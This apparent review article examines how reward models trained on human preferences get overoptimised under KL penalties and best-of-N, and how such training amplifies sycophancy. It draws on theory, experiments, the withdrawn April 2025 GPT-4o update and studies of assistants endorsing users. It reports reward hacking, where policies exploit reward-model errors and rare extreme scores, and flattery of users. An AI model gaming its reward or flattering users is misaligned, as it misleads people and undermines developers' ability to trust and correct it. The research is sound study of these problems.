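| Base policy | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.35 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 32% | 1.22 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 2.00 | −0.99 |

Training at first mostly replaces ordinary answers with good ones, which are a hundred times as common as flawed ones, and later replaces good answers with flawed ones. One rare error of moderate size is therefore enough to reproduce the hump.

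*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible outcomes for true reward under best-of-N and similar methods: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite this paper as proof that decline is inevitable, but it includes steady improvement as a possible outcome.

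The curve can have more than one turning point even when the true reward is bounded, contrary to another claim by Khalaf and colleagues. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score falls between the 60th and 80th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. Under best-of-N, true reward rises to 0.30 at N = 3, falls to 0.03 around N = 25 and climbs to 0.63 by N = 1,000. A developer who sees a decline can't be sure that it will continue, but it would be rash to count on a recovery.

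Actual training also falls short of the theoretical optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence by sampling from base models for summarisation and safety tasks. Best-of-N came close to this optimum throughout. Direct preference optimisation and two reinforcement learning algorithms, one of them proximal policy optimisation, fell well below it even after an extensive search over settings. Formulas for the optimal policy therefore describe best-of-N better than a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

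### Averaging several reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel many of them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a version of this for a developer who trains n reward models independently by the same procedure and optimises their average score. As n grows, the true reward the developer achieves approaches what they would get by optimising the average of all the reward models the procedure could produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many models.

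If the mistakes cancel completely, that average is the true reward, and a large ensemble solves the problem. In the example above, suppose one model in five scores the flawed answers at 2 and the others correctly score them at −1. The average is −0.4, so the policy avoids those answers. But if every model scores them at 2, the average is also 2, and the ensemble is no better than a single model.

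Shared mistakes are likely because developers often build all the models in an ensemble from one language model. If they also use one set of comparisons, every model learns from the same rater errors. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the penalty falls. If all scores lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1, the worst-case bound multiplies the ensemble's remaining error by nearly 5 billion. Typical behaviour may be far better, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles.

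### Does the KL penalty protect against large errors?

The flawed answers in the table scored only one point more than the good ones, and a β of 0.35 limited them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied what happens when errors can be enormous. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The answer depends on how quickly extreme values of the learned reward become rare under the base policy. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns are a familiar example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any reward level and any positive limit on KL divergence from the base policy, some policy has an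 expected learned reward above that level and stays within the limit.

For example, suppose the reward model gives an answer a score of 10,000, and the base policy produces it with probability 10⁻⁸. Raising the probability to 10⁻³ adds about 10 to the expected proxy reward. The KL divergence is roughly 10⁻³ × log(10⁵), or about 0.01 nats. If the proxy reward were normally distributed, a divergence of 0.01 nats could raise the expected proxy reward by at most 0.14 standard deviations.

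More extreme answers can raise the average score with even less KL divergence. If the chance of exceeding x is 1/x², a score above a million has probability 10⁻¹². Raising that probability to 10⁻⁵ again adds about 10 to the average score, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. In both cases the policy almost always behaves as before, so true reward hardly changes unless the extreme answer really is extremely good or bad.

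The theorem guarantees that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. With β fixed at 1, the optimal policy would give the answer almost every time, because doing so adds only about 18 nats of KL divergence and yields a proxy reward of 10,000. Anyone reading its output would notice. The low-divergence version is more of a danger when developers cap the KL divergence or adjust β to hold it at a target, since rare extreme answers then raise proxy reward with the least divergence. Kwa and colleagues think it likely that true reward would hardly improve in that case.

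This cannot happen with light tails, because a small KL divergence then permits only a small gain in proxy reward. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true reward without limit. This is because the exact solution multiplies each answer's probability by exp((true reward + error)/β), which splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error. Since the error is independent of the true reward, the second factor doesn't change the policy's distribution of true reward. Provided the averages are finite, the policy obtains exactly as much true reward as it would by optimising the true reward at the same β, although it moves further from the base policy.

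Gao and colleagues worked out a simple case in which true reward and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Half of any rise in proxy reward is then a rise in true reward, so the proxy overstates the improvement, but true reward never falls.

Independence is a strong assumption, and plausible substitutes for it don't work. Kwa and colleagues consider a reward model that scores very good and very bad answers exactly but adds noise to the scores of middling ones. Its error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, yet nearly all the highest scores go to middling answers whose scores were raised by noise. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore leads the policy to produce middling answers.

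To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked roughly normally distributed on 16,000 texts from a chat model, but its scores on random tokens (word fragments) were ambiguous. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal on 30,000 strings of random tokens. Sampling can easily miss rare extremes, so they also searched directly for strings that the larger model would overrate. The best one scored about two points above the chat model's average, so using it 1% of the time would add only about 0.02 to expected reward. The string was so improbable that using it this often would also increase the KL divergence from the chat model by 13 nats.

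More recent work on ordinary text supports the same conclusion. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that widely used open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data. They had to create heavy tails artificially, for instance by raising scores to the eighth power while keeping their signs, which makes the extremes far larger without changing the ranking of answers. With these modified scores and a KL penalty, the score from a second, stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

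Heavy tails can also appear when a policy searches for them. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by feeding it raw tokens without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a separate reward model's rating of the text rose and then fell. The setup favoured the attacker much more than ordinary training does, but it shows that a light tail on typical answers does not guarantee a light tail when a policy is optimised against the reward model.

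A different penalty, Rényi divergence, worked better in both experiments. It is a family of measures that includes KL divergence as a limiting case, and it penalises large increases in probability more heavily. Its second-order version is the logarithm of one plus the χ² divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues used. Raising an answer's probability from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³ gives a second-order Rényi divergence of about 4.6 nats, compared with a KL divergence of 0.01. Zhang and colleagues prove that capping Rényi divergence limits the rise in proxy reward for a broad class of heavy tails, though not for tails as heavy as 1/x². The proof doesn't show that true reward will improve.

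The KL penalty itself still has no comparable guarantees. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves regret bounds for imperfect reward estimates, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy-tailed errors to future work.

If the errors in current reward models are mostly light-tailed, they must depend on the true reward to produce the falls that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues favour this explanation, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. Gao and colleagues suggested a similar cause. Among ordinary answers, longer ones may be better, so a reward model learns to favour length and keeps favouring it after extra length stops helping, which can happen without any extreme scores.

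### From gold models to people and products

A gold model is consistent, inexpensive to query and available at every step, but it only stands in for human raters. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments measure the gap between the reward model and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. Raters may, for example, choose an answer that only appears to do what they asked. The gold model and its proxies also had the same architecture, so the proxies may have matched it more closely than they would match people. Both points suggest that real training could go wrong sooner than the curves imply.

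The gold model's scores also become doubtful as answers move away from its training data. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line. When the researchers used another large language model to compare stories from the two kinds of training, it chose the one the gold model favoured in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. So a rise or fall in the gold score may not reflect a change in the quality of the writing.

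There is less evidence from production systems. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes a "recurring shape" of RLHF runs, in which training reward rises while downstream evaluations peak and then decline. The lecture's main product example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 after good results on its offline benchmarks and in user tests, then withdrew three days later. As far as the public documents on their training show, developers have not published curves of human ratings against KL divergence for current assistants, so outsiders cannot tell how close those assistants are to their peaks.

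Developers can detect over-optimisation by scoring the policy with a second reward model. Lambert recounts that Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, and optimised against only one. When the two scores diverge, the policy is exploiting errors found only in the model it was optimised against. This check will miss errors that raters made throughout the data, because both models will have learned them.

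Lambert calls the KL penalty the main way to limit optimisation in practice. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like early stopping. With or without it, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, although they warn that this may depend on training settings. A penalty can also be too strong. In Raychev and colleagues' tests, the weakest penalty gave the highest peak gold rating, 1,122 at β = 0.002, compared with 357 at β = 0.1. That may not hold for longer training or a worse judge.

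Stopping early requires some measure other than the proxy reward. According to Lambert, the developers of the open language model Olmo 3 released a saved version that did better in mathematics, coding and reasoning, rather than versions that scored higher on chat tests judged by an AI.

Limiting the range of the reward removes the extreme scores in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, but it can also remove information that matters. For example, a trading agent whose reward stops changing beyond some limit has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss. Overoptimisation can also occur within a limited range, as in the table above, where every proxy reward lies between 0 and 2.

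Fresh comparisons address the errors themselves. Suppose a developer divides training into k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k, and trains a new reward model on the latest policy's answers before each round. If the coefficients a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement learning formula gives

gain = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would yield about 2.4 times the gain. Gao and colleagues did not test this formula, and it can't hold for unlimited k, because it would then predict unlimited improvement. Further rounds help because the new comparisons include answers that the old reward model overrated, so raters can mark them down. If the raters also overrate those answers, for instance because the answers agree with their views, each new round will teach the same mistake.

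## Why can training on preferences make an assistant agree with users?

Sycophancy means endorsing a user's conduct or their stated or implied views when accuracy or sound judgement calls for disagreement. Raters can unintentionally teach it by choosing an answer slightly more often when it matches what the user said. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how this bias passes from the raters' comparisons into the reward model, and how optimisation then turns a small difference in reward into a large change in behaviour.

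### How optimisation amplifies a small difference

They begin with a fixed reward and a prompt that conveys a false belief. For any behaviour an answer might show, such as agreeing with the user, the KL-penalised optimum satisfies

change in frequency = covariance of the behaviour with exp(reward/β) / Z

This is the identity that Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived for true reward, applied to any behaviour: exp(reward/β)/Z is the new-to-old probability ratio, and the covariance is again over the base policy's answers. (The β in Shapira and colleagues' paper is the reciprocal of the KL penalty weight, so a larger value there means stronger optimisation.)

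Suppose agreeing answers score 1.2, correcting answers score 1.0, and the base policy agrees 30% of the time. At β = 0.2, the ratio of agreeing to correcting answers grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and the policy agrees 54% of the time. At β = 0.1, the factor is 7.4 and the policy agrees 76% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.2 means raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, a preference weak enough that it would be easy to miss in the data.

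If the base policy agrees 1% of the time, training at β = 0.2 raises this to only 2.7%. A model that assigns high probability to its factual answers, even after a user contradicts them, produces few agreeing answers for training to favour. Stronger optimisation can still overcome this, since at β = 0.05 the same model would agree 36% of the time.

When optimisation is weak, the formula reduces to

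change ≈ share agreeing × share correcting × difference in average reward / β

Training then makes the assistant agree with users more if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, and less if they score lower. Shapira and colleagues call this difference in average scores the reward tilt.

A similar result holds for best-of-N, in which an answer's weight depends on its rank instead of its score. In the example, best-of-4 returns an agreeing answer unless all four draws are corrections, so it agrees 76% of the time. This rate would be the same if the score gap were 0.001 instead of 0.2.

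### Rare answers with very high scores

As optimisation grows, the highest-scoring answers come to dominate, so average reward becomes a poor guide to whether training will increase agreement. Suppose one correcting answer in a thousand scores 3, and everything else in the example stays the same. Agreeing answers still have the higher average reward, 1.2 against 1.002. Agreement rises from 30% to 38% at β = 0.5, but falls to 5% at β = 0.2, where the rare correction gets a multiplier about 8,000 times that of an agreeing answer.

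The reversal can also go the other way. Suppose corrections score 1.2, ordinary agreeing answers score 1.0, and one agreeing answer in a thousand scores 3. Training then reduces agreement to 23% at β = 0.5 but raises it to 78% at β = 0.2. A developer who checked only the weaker optimization, at β = 0.5, would conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy.

### Which rater preferences favour agreement

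Shapira and colleagues trace the reward's tilt towards agreement to how raters compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one. To measure rater bias, they calculate the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer in each pair, which is the logarithm of the probability of choosing it divided by the probability of choosing the correcting answer, and then average over the pairs. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and data are unlimited, this average equals the tilt, so the reward favours agreement on average exactly when the measure is positive.

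Agreement can win most comparisons with corrections and still get a lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons, while the tenth is so servile that it wins only 1%. Agreement wins 54% of the time overall, but its average log-odds of winning is −0.09, so corrections get the higher average reward. But the policy at β = 1 would still agree more often, 37% of the time instead of 30%, because optimisation makes the servile answers rarer and the other agreeing answers more common. The sign of the bias measure therefore predicts the direction of change only for weak optimisation.

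The result also needs a margin when the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit. If all the choice rates lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions of them are off by two percentage points on average, the measure must exceed 0.22 to guarantee a positive tilt. A 55% preference for agreement gives 0.20, which is slightly too low.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the second cause makes sycophancy worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

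Evidence from real comparisons is mixed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly answers in three human preference datasets validated the user. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the preferred answer was more validating in 35.5% of comparisons and less validating in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries.

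These gaps include cases where the user was right, and they were often largest in those cases. For false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but −2.3 in Community Alignment. Raters in some settings therefore reward unwarranted agreement, though this preference is not universal. These figures are based on counts of wins, so they don't establish the sign of Shapira and colleagues' measure.

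Preference data can favor some forms of agreement and not others. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor agreement with users. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken guess or, after the model had answered, a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. They scored all 128 with three public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30 to 40% of prompts. This share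 was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better.

The instructions may have changed more than how much the answers agreed with the user. An answer written to support the user may also be warmer or more assertive, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. At least one prompt also has no obvious error to correct, because the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

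Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used a different test and found a similar problem. They used only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no view. When the user suggested a wrong answer, five reward models favoured it 24% to 63% of the time. The four newer models did better than the oldest, but one still favoured the wrong answer 58% of the time.

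The tilt predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall. Shapira and colleagues divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-N to a different model's answers. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This shows that the tilt carries over from one model's answers to another's, but the test was favourable because they used the same reward model to measure the tilt and select the answers. Because the test compared groups of prompts, it also did not show how accurately the tilt predicts the change on a single prompt.

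They also found that a model trained with proximal policy optimisation was more sycophantic than the model it started from. This is weaker support for the theory because the public reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so we would expect sycophancy to fall if we only counted prompts. But the overall change also depends on how strongly the reward model favours agreement or correction on each prompt and on how unsure the base policy is, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem.

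Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a more controlled test of reinforcement learning, training a 3-billion-parameter model on scores from an AI judge with 20 pairs of grading instructions. One set in each pair stressed a value such as supportiveness or social harmony, and the other stressed its opposite. After 10 training steps, the first kind of instructions led to 0.3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than the second. After 1,000 steps the difference was 3 points, and all 20 pairs showed it. The researchers had picked values likely to reward sycophancy, and randomly chosen values gave differences in both directions. The experiment supports the idea that optimisation amplifies a tilt towards agreement in the scores, but does not show how common such tilts are.

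Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports replacing human raters with rules or AI models. That helps only if the replacement is less biased toward agreeing with users. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them more sycophantic and asked people and three commercial language models to choose between the versions. The language models chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Those models are now old, but the result shows that AI feedback can make the problem worse.

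Preference training can also reduce sycophancy, which is consistent with the theorem. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement fell about tenfold between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, two 70-billion-parameter models that share base weights but differ in later training. But it rose 3.6-fold when direct preference optimisation turned the smaller model Mistral into Zephyr.

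### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

penalty = β × log(M(agreeing) / M(correcting))

where M is the average of exp(reward/β) over the base policy's answers of that kind. If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. In the first example the penalty is 0.2, the difference in scores, at every β. In the example where a few agreeing answers score 3, it is zero at β = 0.5 and 0.43 at β = 0.2.

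They prove that, among policies that agree no more often than the base policy, the one this penalty produces is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum. The penalty is the same for every agreeing answer, so training can still favour the better-written ones. It does not reduce existing sycophancy, so a base policy that agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time will still do so after training.

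A separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, so they also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This keeps average sycophancy steady but lets it rise on some prompts and fall on others. They did not train a model with either penalty. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

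The penalty is meant to apply only to false beliefs, so the developer must identify which beliefs are false. If the developer mistakes a true belief for a false one, the penalty discourages the assistant from agreeing with a user who is right. Suppose the base policy agrees with such a user 80% of the time, and agreement scores 0.2 higher than disagreement. Without the penalty, training at β = 0.1 would raise agreement to 97%. A mistaken penalty of 0.2 would keep it at 80%, and one of 0.4 would cut it to 35%.

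This distinction is also hard to make with other ways of suppressing agreement. Fein and colleagues tried removing the part of a reward model's internal activity that represented agreement with the user, but they could not reduce the model's preference for wrong suggestions without also reducing its preference for right ones or causing other problems. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that sycophancy and the tendency to update on information in the prompt had a correlation of 0.90 across open-weight models.

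Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, used direct preference optimisation to train four small models to keep correct answers when users objected without evidence. This worked in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. In nine of those 12, the models also became less likely to correct a wrong answer when given real evidence, on at least one of two measures. In the worst case, unwarranted changes of answer fell by 33 percentage points and warranted ones by about 50. When Ma and colleagues trained that model both to resist baseless objections and to accept real evidence, unwarranted changes fell by 26 points on the same dataset and warranted ones rose slightly. Joint training did not work everywhere, but this result shows that the trade-off can be avoided.

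Giving models enough room to reason may also help. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models could not finish reasoning, suppressing sycophancy also suppressed self-correction. When they had enough room, the two were no longer linked, and a user's objection led to more self-correction than sycophancy.

Another option is to correct the comparisons. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) use a language model to estimate whether each choice reflects a cognitive bias, and give suspect choices less weight when fitting the reward. If raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one 55% of the time, the fitted reward would favour correction as long as each choice of agreement had less than about 82% of the weight of a choice of correction. The method worked with simulated raters who were usually wrong, on questions designed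 to trigger errors such as the gambler's fallacy. Horter and colleagues did not test it on sycophancy, where the language model would again have to tell justified agreement from flattery.

### Length and formatting

The covariance formula applies to any measurable feature of an answer. For length, weak optimisation gives

change in average length ≈ covariance of length and reward / β

This formula is exact if length and reward are jointly normal under the base policy. Suppose lengths have a standard deviation of 80 words, rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.2. Answers then grow by 16 words on average at β = 1 and by 80 words at β = 0.2. The formula doesn't depend on whether the extra words are useful.

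Much of the apparent improvement from RLHF in early chat models came from longer answers. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred answers to clinical questions were also systematically longer, but not safer.

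Some of these preferences come from people. In a sample of training data examined by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one answer had it. In the controlled test, preference models chose the list version 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of cases for lists, compared with more than half for jargon and vagueness. Reward models therefore mostly share their preference for lists with raters, while their preference for jargon is more of a learning error.

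Developers have since corrected for length, sometimes too much. Fein and colleagues gave reward models wrong and correct answers to school mathematics problems, with the correct answer either short or padded. The oldest model favoured padding, but several newer ones penalised it enough that they more often scored the wrong answer higher when the correct one was padded.

Penalising one feature can also cause training to reinforce another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with increasing penalties on length. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy. This is probably because expressing doubt takes extra words, which a length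 penalty discourages.

The same could happen with sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged at fault in a dispute. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the other answers, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. According to the covariance formula, penalising length would favour those shorter answers if nothing else differed. In the training experiment, however, the length penalty had no statistically significant effect on how often the model gave in to users.

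## Do assistants in use flatter people, and is human feedback the cause?

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering to its users. OpenAI then published two accounts of what had gone wrong, naming users' approval as one likely cause.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model praised people too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

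OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

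The formula for KL-penalised training shows how small changes can add up. Suppose the primary signal scores flattering answers 0.1 below candid ones, and two changes each raise the score of flattering answers by 0.06. Candid answers still score higher after either change alone, but after both, flattering answers score 0.02 higher. If the base policy flatters 30% of the time and β is 0.05, the trained policy flatters 5% of the time with neither change, 16% with one and 39% with both. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI gives no weights in either account.

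The company's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, instead emphasizes that OpenAI had adjusted the model's default personality to make it feel more intuitive and had focused too much on short-term feedback. It describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a regular part of training, whereas the later account presents the April signal as an addition. The April change may have been in how the data entered the reward or in how much weight they were given.

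OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because they relied on similar feedback. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, and its other offline evaluations generally looked good. It also tried the model on a small group of users, who liked it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and their usage. But if users like being flattered, a test of whether they like the model can't detect flattery. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

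Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or personality even when user tests look good, and to giving hands-on testing more weight. It also planned to run trials with volunteers before some releases and to use feedback in a way that favours long-term satisfaction.

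The episode is only moderate evidence about whether human feedback causes flattery. OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an "early assessment". It does not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much that signal contributed. OpenAI also does not describe the primary signal, which may have come from human comparisons. If it did, one kind of human feedback was restraining sycophancy while another encouraged it. A paid rater comparing two answers to a stranger's question has less reason to enjoy flattery than a user who has just described their own problem.

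### How often assistants take the user's side

GPT-4o sided with users long before the faulty update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 models, including a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, with human judgements.

The researchers collected answers from people and AI models to 3,027 requests for personal advice. The human answers came from Reddit users and professional columnists. An AI judge classified each answer as explicitly endorsing what the person had done or planned, explicitly rejecting it, or doing neither. Among the answers that took a side, 39% of the human ones endorsed the action or plan, compared with an average of 87% for the models.

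The paper's headline finding is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Fortune (2026) repeated that wording, which would normally mean about one and a half times as often, but the technology site The Decoder correctly reported gaps of 38 to 55 percentage points. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the underlying counts for one dataset, where the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did, a gap of about 48 points. The 49 is probably an average over this dataset and two others.

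One of the other datasets contains 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose only posts where the community had blamed the writer, and the models cleared the writer 51% of the time. Random guessing would clear 50%, so this result alone can't distinguish flattery from poor judgement. The remaining dataset has 6,560 statements about harmful or dubious actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. When the models took a side, they endorsed the action 47% of the time on average, ranging from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. This dataset had no human rate for comparison.

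These percentages leave out most of the answers. On the advice questions, the median model took an explicit side only 885 times, and different models did so on different questions. When every answer is counted, people endorsed the user 12% of the time and GPT-5, the newest model in the study, 39%, while two small models were about level with people. Most of the models still endorsed the user more often than people did, but the size of the gap depends on how one treats answers that give help without passing judgement.

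### Why users' ratings reward flattery

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as someone whom Reddit users had blamed in a dispute, then read an answer that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed either to defend their conduct or to condemn it.

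On a seven-point scale, people who received support judged themselves more in the right than those who received criticism, by 1.5 to 2 points in the imagined disputes and 1 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1 to 1.5 points in the imagined disputes and 0.5 in the real ones. When some participants wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support. People trusted the same answer less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

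In all three experiments, participants nonetheless rated the quality of the supportive answers 9 to 15% higher, trusted their source more and said they were more likely to return to it. After the live conversations, the rated likelihood of returning was 13% higher for the supportive model than for the critical one.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they measure the difference between support and criticism but not how far either moved people from their original views. Cheng and colleagues found neutral answers hard to write because people often read them as approval. In the live conversations, the critical model had instructions to treat the user's conduct as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whatever the facts. People may prefer a flattering model to one that accuses them, but still like a fair-minded one best.

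Even with this limitation, the ratings show a problem for any training signal based on users' reactions. A thumbs-up records how someone felt on reading an answer. The harm from bad advice comes later, and part of it falls on other people, such as a friend who never gets an apology. A reward model that predicted these ratings perfectly would still favour flattery wherever flattery pleases. The covariance theorem implies that optimisation can turn a small advantage in reward into a large change in behaviour. More data of this kind would not help, and data on how often people return have the same weakness.

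Users may also find it hard to recognise the flattery they are rewarding. In written comments after the live conversations, 7% of those who had talked to the flattering model called it objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% who said this of the critical model.

Cheng and colleagues think training on user satisfaction has "likely already shifted" models towards appeasement. Their experiments show that such training would reward appeasement, but they did not train a model on the ratings they collected.

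### Which kinds of sycophancy have fallen?

Cheng and colleagues tested the models between March and August 2025. The Claude model was Sonnet 3.7 and the Gemini model was 1.5 Flash, both now several generations old. Their results therefore can't show whether the Claude, GPT and Gemini models of late 2026 flatter people less.

The counts do allow a comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5, which gives a mixed picture:

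| Share of all answers | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice: endorsed the user's action | 19% | 39% |
| Personal advice: rejected it | 2% | 4% |
| Harmful or dubious actions: endorsed | 15% | 4% |
| Harmful or dubious actions: rejected | 7% | 3% |

GPT-5 explicitly endorsed harmful conduct much less often than GPT-4o did, but it also objected to such conduct less often. When users made ordinary requests for advice, it endorsed them twice as often as GPT-4o did. So one kind of sycophancy may fall between two models while another rises.

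A model can score lower on factual questions because a user's suggestion pulls more strongly on its answer or because it held that answer less firmly. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately, in log-odds. If the correct answer leads a wrong one by 2 and a user's suggestion shifts the log-odds by 1.5 toward the wrong one, the model still answers correctly. If the lead is only 1, the same suggestion changes the answer.

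Yao and colleagues tested 13 open models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Post-training made the preferred answer's lead over the alternatives roughly two to twenty times larger. The models then changed their answers less often, even when a suggestion shifted their preferences as much as before. The larger lead also made their wrong answers harder to correct.

The post-trained models were much less firm once a conversation had begun. On questions they could otherwise answer correctly, they adopted a user's wrong suggestion 12 to 52% of the time when it came with the question, and 61 to 100% of the time when the same sentence came as a reply to their answer. A test that puts the user's view in the opening question can therefore badly underestimate how often a model gives way to pushback.

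### What checkpoints show about the cause

The usual explanation of sycophancy, that training on human feedback causes it, comes largely from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. They found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. They also found a plausible mechanism, since people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. But a year earlier, Ethan Perez and colleagues had found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency.

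Some developers of open models publish checkpoints, copies of the model saved after each stage of training, so researchers can look for the stage where sycophancy appears. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, did this for SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over the three models, their results were:

| Behaviour | Base model | After fine-tuning on example answers | After preference training | Final model |
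|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer when challenged | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
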